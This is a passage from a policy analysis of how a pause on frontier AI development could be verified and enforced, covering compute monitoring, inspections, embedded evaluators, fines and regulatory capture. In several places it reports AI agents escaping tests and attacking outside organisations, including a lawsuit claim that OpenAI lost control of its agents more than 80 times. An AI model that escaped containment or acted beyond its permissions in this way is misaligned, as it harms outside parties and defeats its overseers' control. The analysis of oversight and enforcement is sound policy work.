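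None of this works for small clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Eight such chips use about as much power as an electric car charging at home, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers usually have to test them again at a larger scale, which is easier to detect.

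### What the chips are running

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected, because they use this information for billing. Inspectors could use the same records. A pause order would have to require similar records from developers that run their own data centres.

Software can also classify computing jobs from signals such as power use and network traffic. In tests that Ansari reports, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy. If 10 of 1,000 running jobs were forbidden training runs and the software misjudged 5% of each kind, it would flag nine or ten of the forbidden runs but also about 50 lawful jobs. Only about one alarm in six would be real. Inspectors could use the alarms to decide where to look, but an alarm would not prove a breach.

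The 95% figure also comes from settings where nobody was trying to mislead the software. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, studied the harder case, in which the operator tries to mislead it. They used readings that Nvidia chips always make available, so the monitoring does not slow the chips down. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead measures the electric current flowing into a chip. A sensor on the power supply does not depend on software that the company controls. But the measurements come from a single type of chip, and a frontier data centre has tens of thousands of chips working together.

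Training has also become harder to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever worked, so the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which is similar to the work of serving customers. Inspectors therefore need the company's records of each job as well as physical signals.

Researchers are working on ways to check those records. In one method, the developer saves snapshots of a model during training, and inspectors rerun selected stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trust. If the company described the run truthfully, rerunning a stretch from one snapshot produces the next. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, still only an outline design, that would record the network traffic entering and leaving a cluster so that inspectors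 could later check it against the work the company declared.

With hardware-based attestation, a chip uses a key installed by its manufacturer to sign a statement about the software it is running. Nvidia's H100 can already do this, but Ansari reports that the current versions do not cover work spread over several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's computations are further off. Ansari cites an estimate that they will take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough, so a government that orders a pause in 2027 will have to manage without them.

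A much cruder fallback is to have the chips switched off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to do this wherever inspectors cannot otherwise be confident about what the chips are doing. Inspectors can confirm that the chips are off with a meter and regular visits. But chips that are off cannot serve customers either, so the method suits a single suspicious site better than a whole industry, where it would be expensive.

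### Inspecting a sample of sites

Inspectors can visit data centres without any new technology, but they may not have enough staff to visit them all. Suppose that companies have declared 50 sites, that 2 are in breach, and that inspectors choose 10 at random. They miss both breaches only if both sites are among the 40 they do not visit. The chance of that is 40/50 for one site and then 39/49 for the other. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore

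1 − (40 × 39)/(50 × 49) ≈ 36%

With 30 sites inspected, it rises to 1 − (20 × 19)/(50 × 49), or about 84%.

The calculation assumes that the list of sites is complete, that companies do not know which sites the inspectors will choose, and that the breach is still going on or has left evidence. Above all, it assumes that inspectors will recognise a breach. That may well be false, because a server room used for a forbidden training run looks like any other. The table shows the results if inspectors recognise only half of the breaches at the sites they visit.

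| Sites inspected | Chance of finding a breach if inspectors recognise every one | Chance if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 19% |
| 30 | 84% | 51% |
| 50 | 100% | 75% |

Inspectors who visit 30 sites and recognise every breach are more likely to catch one than inspectors who visit all 50 and recognise half. Spending on better records and expert staff may therefore achieve more than spending on extra visits. Repeated visits also help. If inspectors draw a new sample of 10 sites every month and recognise what they see, they have a 93% chance of catching a breach that continues at the same two sites for six months.

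Visits need to become more frequent as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of restraint between rival countries, shows that compute keeps growing during a pause, so a secret project can reach the frozen frontier faster. The same is true of companies within one country. A training run that takes a month when the pause starts takes two weeks once the company has doubled its chips, and about five days if its methods have also become three times as productive. A monthly inspection could miss that run.

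A government can keep inspectors permanently at the largest sites, where continuous checks matter most, and send inspectors to smaller data centres at random. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so ten sites with one post each would need about 50.

### Whether new models are in use inside the company

If an order forbids a company from using new models in its own research, most of the evidence is inside the company, in its access records, its code and the requests that employees and AI agents send to those models.

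One useful record is the date a model became available to most of a company's staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used such dates when it studied Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. If an order imposed a waiting period, inspectors could use the date to check whether the company had complied, provided they could also confirm which version of the model the staff were using.

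Scher lists 28 ways of checking restrictions on research and considers automated review the best for companies that have declared themselves. Software would read the code and the requests to the models, and pass only suspicious cases to a human inspector, which would protect most trade secrets. Companies already scan customers' requests for prohibited uses, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to an outsider that the scan covers everything, or that the reviewing AI is reliable. Companies could already use simpler methods, such as registering research plans in advance, keeping records for inspectors, and having at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden work is going on. Scher warns that such statements would do little against a capable adversary, but an honest employee asked to sign one may raise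 a concern that would otherwise stay private.

Inspectors could also test a company's models at intervals, since an unexplained jump in ability could be a sign of forbidden work. But in METR's study at Anthropic, such measurements were imprecise. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions were. If a law had limited Anthropic to 1.5 times its earlier pace, METR could not have said with confidence whether the company was breaking it. The SAFE AI Act's proposed limits on capability growth would face the same problem.

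### The evaluators now inside companies

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders used to test the final version of a model shortly before its release, and that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

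Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms below come from the companies and the evaluators.

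| Evaluator and company | Task | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a further test of its monitoring is planned | The first assessment covers only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people assess for four months whether models work against their developers' intentions | Can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
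| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks from early December | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the internal workings of models to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four agreements but says they do not fulfil that promise. Transluce likewise says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for further access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

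None of these evaluators has the job of checking a pause. METR's work at OpenAI concerns one training run, so it would not reveal whether there was another. Transluce is barred from publishing results about internal models, which are the models a company might secretly use during a pause. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a government-backed pause, they would have to go to the government as well.

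In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable during a race and would be stronger during a pause, when competitors would have time to copy what they read. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but a rival deciding whether to keep its own models idle may want more assurance. A public body with access to the full evidence could confirm METR's conclusion without publishing the secrets behind it.

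The evaluators' judgement has still been useful. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR calculated from one of the company's indicators that the figure was 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models in use in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If crossing such a threshold triggered a pause, the developer would have a strong reason to report that it had not done so, and only an outsider with access to private data could dispute the report.

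In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The lack of settled methods is a serious problem for any pause that ends when developers meet a safety condition. It matters less for checking that they have stopped, because an evaluator does not need to know how dangerous a model would have been to confirm that it is not being trained.

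#### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators was bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. American bank examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can order a bank to stop unsafe practices and remove its executives, and corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime. METR, by contrast, is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and also questions METR's staffing and independence.

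Gyges is right about legal authority. A company that was about to break a pause could refuse a request for records or end the arrangement, and the evaluators could do little except say so publicly, which would at least warn the other companies. METR does have one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are normally confidential. It can publish without Anthropic's permission, which could give the other participants in a pause the information they need.

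Legal powers also do not guarantee that an examiner notices a problem. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in its London office, although one federal agency alone had about 65 examiners at the bank. That is more than ten times as many people as METR has at Anthropic, and banking has well-established accounts and rules. The examiners had received some of the warning signs but did not follow them up in time.

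Nuclear regulation is a closer model for data centres. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since 1978, as Scher notes, and it can order a reactor to shut down. Congress could give AI inspectors similar rights to enter sites without notice, copy records and interview staff privately. It could also make lying to them a crime. Private evaluators could still do much of the technical work under contract to the government.

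### The government testing bodies

CAISI, the US testing body, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and has little experience of policing companies. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in the 2024 financial year. At $300,000 per person for pay and overheads, that would employ about 33 people, fewer than the 50 needed to staff one post at each of ten data centres. CAISI depends on companies' agreement to see unreleased models, and it cannot enter a data centre without the owner's consent, demand computing records or make an employee answer questions.

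The UK AI Security Institute is larger. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of them recruited from AI companies and universities. It tests models before release and studies how well safeguards and monitoring work. Like CAISI, it depends on developers' consent. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had worked with both institutes, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. Such cooperation helps a government find out what a model can do, but not how many other models the company is training.

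Either institute could already advise on a pause and judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. To check compliance, they would need new legal powers and many more people, including specialists in data centres, chips and forensic accounting. Since the SAFE AI Act's main powers would take 18 months to come into force, a government that wants to be able to pause sooner could hire and train inspectors now, and let them practise at companies that volunteer.

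### Employees as a source of evidence

Employees can reveal things that power meters and databases don't show, such as a secret project or a false label on a training run. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to detect covert projects. Suppose 20 people know about a forbidden run and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance of reporting, the total falls to about 40%. If AI systems do most of the work and only five people know, it is about 23% even without that fear. Employees may therefore become less useful as witnesses just as recursive self-improvement makes a pause more urgent.

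OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. The company said they had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe the violations in more detail (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

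The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI justified the dismissal by citing how Korbak had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. In the same letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

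Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared. OpenAI may have had good reason to act, since an employee who passes on secrets carelessly can do real harm even with good intentions. Either way, an employee who knows of a forbidden training run now has to wonder whether telling an evaluator could lead to dismissal. Apollo's agreement adds to the difficulty because the company has to confirm what an employee said unless Apollo can establish it in another way, and during a pause that would mean confirming evidence against itself.

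A pause order could remove much of this doubt. It could exempt what employees tell authorised inspectors about compliance from any company policy or contract, and give employees a secure channel so that they need not decide which details are safe to send. Existing law offers only part of this protection. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who schedules training runs might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities, so it would protect someone who reported a breach of a mandatory pause, but probably not of a purely voluntary one.

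A government could also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects because of their reports, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. Frontier developers pay some employees millions of dollars a year, so a small reward would hardly make up for a lost career.

### Which terms can be verified

The ratings below assume that the law gives inspectors access to sites, records and staff. Without that access, a government could confidently check only what is visible from outside, such as whether a large data centre is idle.

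| What the order requires | Main evidence | How well inspectors can verify it today |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at a declared site stay off | Meters, cameras and visits | Well |
| No new large data centre goes undeclared | Chip sales, power use and satellite images | Well for the largest sites, less well as size falls |
| A named training run stops | Job records, resident inspectors and staff | Well |
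| No large training run takes place at declared sites | Job records, power and network signals, and inspections | Partly; well only with inspectors on site |
| Set shares of compute go to customers and safety research | Job records and published research | Partly, because the company labels the work |
| New models stay out of AI research for a set time | Access records, request logs and embedded evaluators | Partly |
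| Capabilities grow no faster than a set rate | Repeated tests of internal models | Hardly at all, except for very large breaches |
| No small-scale research on better methods | Staff, interviews and intelligence | Hardly at all |

A drafter who wants rivals to trust the pause should base it on the terms in the upper half of the table, even though they are blunt. Limits on compute shares and internal use would slow recursive self-improvement more directly, but companies should expect some undetected cheating. The government could allow for this by setting those limits lower than it would if it could measure compliance exactly. A ban on small-scale research would mostly restrain people willing to obey it, so its main use would be to deny researchers funding, publication and legal jobs in the field.

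## Penalties and the capacity to impose them

Inspectors will miss some breaches of a coordinated pause, so the penalty for a breach has to be larger than the company's gain from it. How much larger depends on the chance of detection.

### The basic calculation

A company that cares only about money will keep to a pause if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

Inspectors who visit 10 of 50 sites, as in the earlier example, have at best a 36% chance of finding a breach. If the company keeps its gain even when caught, the penalty must be about 2.8 times the gain (1 ÷ 0.36) to deter a breach. If the government can also take the gain away, for example by making the company delete the forbidden model, the company weighs a 64% chance of profiting against a 36% chance of paying the penalty. A penalty of about 1.8 times the gain (0.64 ÷ 0.36) is then enough.

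Existing fines are too small for a company with Anthropic's revenue. Its securities filing reported $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion annualized. The EU's AI Act does not order a pause, but its fines are much higher than those in the American state laws. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion, and with a 36% chance of detection the expected fine would be about $0.7 billion.

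Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in one quarter, or roughly $5.4 billion. If breaking a pause brought the company one more quarter of such growth, the gain would be more than seven times the expected fine. Even if detection were certain, the fine would not deter the company, because it is smaller than the gain. At a 36% chance of detection, the fine would have to be about $15 billion, or 22% of annual revenue, to offset the gain.

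The European ceiling is lower still for a company growing this fast, because the Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year. The maximum fine in 2026 would depend on revenue in 2025. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of that year, and at that rate, 3% of annual revenue is about $170 million. The drafters of a pause could avoid this by using revenue from the latest four quarters instead.

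| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 36% detection |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | About $2 billion for Anthropic at its current revenue | About $0.7 billion |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $360,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $360,000, then about $1.1 million |

Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) and New York's *Section 1427* (New York State Senate) penalize the same conduct: failing to publish a required document, making a forbidden false statement, failing to report an incident, and breaking the company's own safety framework. A company that wrote a promise to pause into its framework could therefore be fined for breaking it. But California's SB 53 lets a company change its framework if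 it publishes the change with reasons, so the company could remove the promise before breaking it.

Revenue is only a rough measure of the gain from cheating. It can overstate the gain because serving more customers costs money (Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter) and because a pause would probably let companies keep selling their existing models. It can also understate the gain because a secret model that speeds up research earns nothing at first but may put the company ahead for years. If a forbidden training run added 1% to the $2 trillion valuation envisaged in Anthropic's leaked prospectus, shareholders would gain $20 billion. With a 36% chance of detection, the fine would have to be about $56 billion to offset that gain.

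### What the formula leaves out

A breach that becomes public can also cost a company customers and staff, which adds to the penalty.

Delay weakens a penalty. If a company can earn 30% a year on its money, a $2 billion fine due in three years costs it only about $0.9 billion today. With recursive self-improvement, a company might also expect to win the AI race before the fine is due.

When a company is fined for violating the pause, its shareholders usually pay, not the people who decided to cheat. An executive whose shares have risen may keep the profit. A modest penalty on the executive personally can therefore deter more than a large one on the company.

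A company may also expect to be too important to punish. In 2012 the US Justice Department settled a money-laundering case against HSBC for $1.9 billion and did not prosecute the bank. Eric Holder, the attorney general, told the Senate a few months later that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute. A frontier developer whose models run in government offices and thousands of businesses could expect similar treatment. A more realistic condition is

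chance of detection × chance that the authorities act × penalty > gain from the breach

If Anthropic thought regulators would act on only half of the breaches they found, the expected European fine would fall from $0.7 billion to less than $0.4 billion.

### Remedies other than fines

| Remedy | Law that allows it now | What would make it credible |
|---|---|---|
| Court order to stop | State laws on public nuisance and unfair competition, though nobody has tested them on a pause | An order naming the forbidden work, with daily fines for disobedience |
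| Loss of a licence | None in the United States, where developers need no licence to train; the EU can restrict or withdraw released models | A licensing law that lets officials suspend new models and leave existing services running |
| Loss of chips or cloud services | Export controls, mainly against foreign developers | A legal duty on suppliers to cut off a company that officials name |
| Ban on public contracts | Federal procurement rules | A second supplier that can do the same work |
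| Liability for damage | Ordinary negligence and nuisance law | Compulsory insurance, and records that link the damage to the model |
| Criminal penalties for executives | Laws against lying to federal officials and defrauding investors | A compliance statement that the chief executive signs personally |

A court order is probably the best of these against an ongoing breach, because it stops the gain as well as punishing it. The daily fine for disobeying would have to be large, since growth of $5.4 billion in a quarter is about $60 million a day. A court or agency can also order a company to delete what it gained. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled with the Federal Trade Commission and agreed to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Deleting a frontier model would remove most of the benefit of a forbidden run, but the researchers would still remember what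 they learned.

Cutting off cloud services would, within hours, stop a company that rents its computers. Blocking sales of new chips works slowly, because the company keeps the ones it has. Both penalties are uneven. Google, for example, designs its own chips and owns its data centres, so it would be less affected by either. A complete cut-off would also harm a company's customers, which makes officials less willing to use it.

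Federal agencies can exclude a contractor, usually for up to three years, but the rules allow this only to protect the government, not to punish the contractor. The threat is also weak if an agency depends on the company's models.

Liability gives a company a reason to avoid accidents, but not necessarily to keep to a pause. No one can sue over a forbidden training run that does no harm, and if a run causes a catastrophe, the damage may exceed everything the company owns. Lawmakers have also been reluctant to extend liability. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the Californian legislature gave up liability provisions to pass SB 53. New York's RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that the European Commission has neglected AI liability, according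 to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

Criminal penalties punish the people who decide to break the rules. In 2017 an American court sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager, to seven years in prison after the company programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Several of his colleagues stayed in Germany, beyond the court's reach. No American law makes breaking an AI pause a crime, but knowingly lying to federal officials can already bring up to five years in prison. If a pause law required chief executives to certify compliance every month, prosecutors would only have to prove that an executive knowingly made a false statement, not that the training run was dangerous.

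### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told a member of parliament that the office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted slightly fewer people in July. Staffing one post around the clock at each of ten data centres would take 50 inspectors, which is more than either count, and the unit has other work to do.

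The Office also has less experience than the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that that team was larger and could draw on years of competition cases. It still took almost two years after opening a case against Musk's platform X to issue a first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. Lawfare cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as the safety unit has now.

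The Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information 22 days later, on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the tests the agents escaped from, so the companies could contest the Office's authority before anyone rules on their conduct.

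By late November the Commission was asking the two companies for more details about how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several advocacy groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged the European Council, where the leaders of the EU's member states meet, to ensure full enforcement of the AI Act. This would mean following up the Commission's questions with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. The letter also asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, including those about their use of compute.

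Less than four months of questions is not slow by the Commission's standards, but a six-month pause would be more than half over.

### State attorneys general

In the United States, state attorneys general enforce both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. They have experienced trial lawyers and can demand documents, though they often rely on outside experts for technical questions. They can also act jointly, as 42 of them did in November 2026 when they opposed a plan by the chatbot company Character.AI to auction its platform and users' private chats (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026).

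California has moved faster than the EU. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, less than four months after the disclosure.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and deceived the public about safety. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and surrender any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint says OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). OpenAI replied that the suit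 singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which are both much older than SB 53. The second may also be the more expensive for a company, because it allows up to $2,500 per violation and courts can count deceptive messages separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under that law and a related one on false advertising. A million violations could in theory cost $2.5 billion, more than the maximum European fine for Anthropic. But this part of the law punishes deception, so it would be easier to use against a company that secretly broke a public promise to pause than against one that announced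 it was resuming.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Attorneys general are therefore willing to sue a frontier developer, but these cases concern products already on the market and rely largely on evidence from customers. A forbidden training run has no customers, so an attorney general would depend on employees, inspectors or the company itself to learn of it.

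### How to recognise each failure

Enforcement can fail because authorities do not detect breaches, because they do not act on them, or because the penalties are too small. Each problem needs a different remedy. Hiring a hundred inspectors achieves little if the maximum fine is $1 million, and raising it to $15 billion deters nobody if officials never impose it.

When an inspectorate reports no breaches, it is hard to tell whether companies are complying or the inspectorate is missing violations. One warning sign is that it keeps learning of breaches from others. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese news report. A government could also test its inspectors by arranging for a volunteer company to start a harmless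 training run without declaring it.

Violations are harder to detect when witnesses have little incentive to report them. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue under SB 53, but they can win only court orders and their lawyers' fees (Regulatory Oversight, *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements*, 2025). The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies, and if it received no reports for a long time, that would be another reason to worry.

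Authorities fail to act when they know of a breach but leave the case undecided. Outsiders can measure the delay if the agency publishes when it learned of each suspected breach and when it decided the case. A pause law should set a deadline for that decision, perhaps 30 days, since a longer investigation could outlast the pause. The Commission's repeated questions to OpenAI and Anthropic may be careful preparation for a contested case. That explanation will be much harder to believe if the Commission is still asking similar questions next summer without having evaluated a model or reached a decision.

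Penalties are too small if companies pay them and keep breaking the rules. In July 2019 Facebook's shares rose on the news that it would pay a $5 billion fine, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating a 2012 privacy order, because investors had expected worse. Company filings can show earlier that a penalty is too small, because listed companies in the United States must tell investors about legal risks that could seriously hurt the business. If a frontier developer left the penalty for breaking a pause out of its filings, its lawyers would probably have concluded that the company could afford it.

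## Regulatory capture and political misuse

A power to stop AI companies' work could also serve people who care little about safety. A leading company might use it to hold back its rivals, a form of regulatory capture. A government might use it to help its friends, punish its critics or take control of the technology. Both dangers grow as the power gets stronger, so a government that creates the power to enforce a pause also has to restrain whoever uses it.

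### Stigler's theory of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. The state can compel people, which no company can do. An industry can ask the state for cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Established companies usually prefer limits on new competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. Stigler's example of such limits was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

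Voters put up with rules that favor a few companies because each voter loses little. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $1 each and gives five companies $20 million each. Each company will hire a lobbyist to support the rule, but hardly anyone will spend a day fighting it to save a dollar.

Stigler tested the theory on American trucking, which by the early 1930s was taking business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with trains. Nationally, states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where most train journeys were too long for trucks to compete, and where the roads were good. These factors explained about half of the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The link with good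 roads could also reflect public concern about highway damage, so the results support Stigler's theory but don't show that industry interests explain everything.

### Carpenter and Moss's test

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but later writers applied the label freely. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that many of them inferred a rule's purpose from whoever gained by it. Nearly every rule benefits somebody, so a search for winners always succeeds. Carpenter and Moss ask for three kinds of evidence instead:

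1. a defensible account of the public interest, which argument or evidence could show to be wrong
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
3. action and intent by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission. Olney expected its supervision to be "almost entirely nominal" and thought it would come to share the railroads' views. The letter proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected the railroads to capture the commission, though writers have often quoted it as proof that they had.

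The test also affects the remedy. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the benefits of regulation but the public still gains from it, so repairing it makes more sense than abolishing it. Drug approval is a possible example of weak capture. The economist Sam Peltzman pointed out that large companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe more easily than small ones (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022), but few people would abolish the requirement for that reason.

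Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules instead of using them to keep competitors out. Either kind could undermine a pause on AI development.

### How a pause could benefit the leading companies

Whether a pause preserves companies' ranking depends on what it limits. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on an ability scale and a rival's scores 60. If the law lets both improve by 10% a quarter, after a year they score about 146 and 88, and the gap has grown from 40 points to about 58. If the law instead sets a ceiling of 110 for everyone, the leader soon has to stop and the rival can catch up. An official who suspects that a leading company wants to protect its position could therefore ask which kind of limit the company would accept. OpenAI's proposed ceilings look better on this test than a uniform limit on growth.

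Compliance costs can also keep out newcomers. If audits, security and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion, but 40% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million. A newcomer might also struggle to raise money for a product it may not be allowed to build.

A pause would also save the leading AI companies money. Each now has to pay for large training runs because the others do. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was only $567 million, so even a modest saving on research could have brought it to break-even. However, long contracts for chips and data centres would limit the savings.

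The burden could be heaviest for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can withdraw it if it proves dangerous, but an open-weight developer cannot take back copies people have already downloaded. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw their models would therefore amount to a ban on open release. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe" for everyone was itself a risk (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral has a commercial interest in saying so, but the difficulty for open-weight developers is real. A pause on training would treat both kinds of developer more equally than a rule about release.

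*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, universities and many other established groups, which, like AI companies, could try to capture a central regulator. These groups might want a pause to continue long after the danger had passed.

### The accusations against Anthropic

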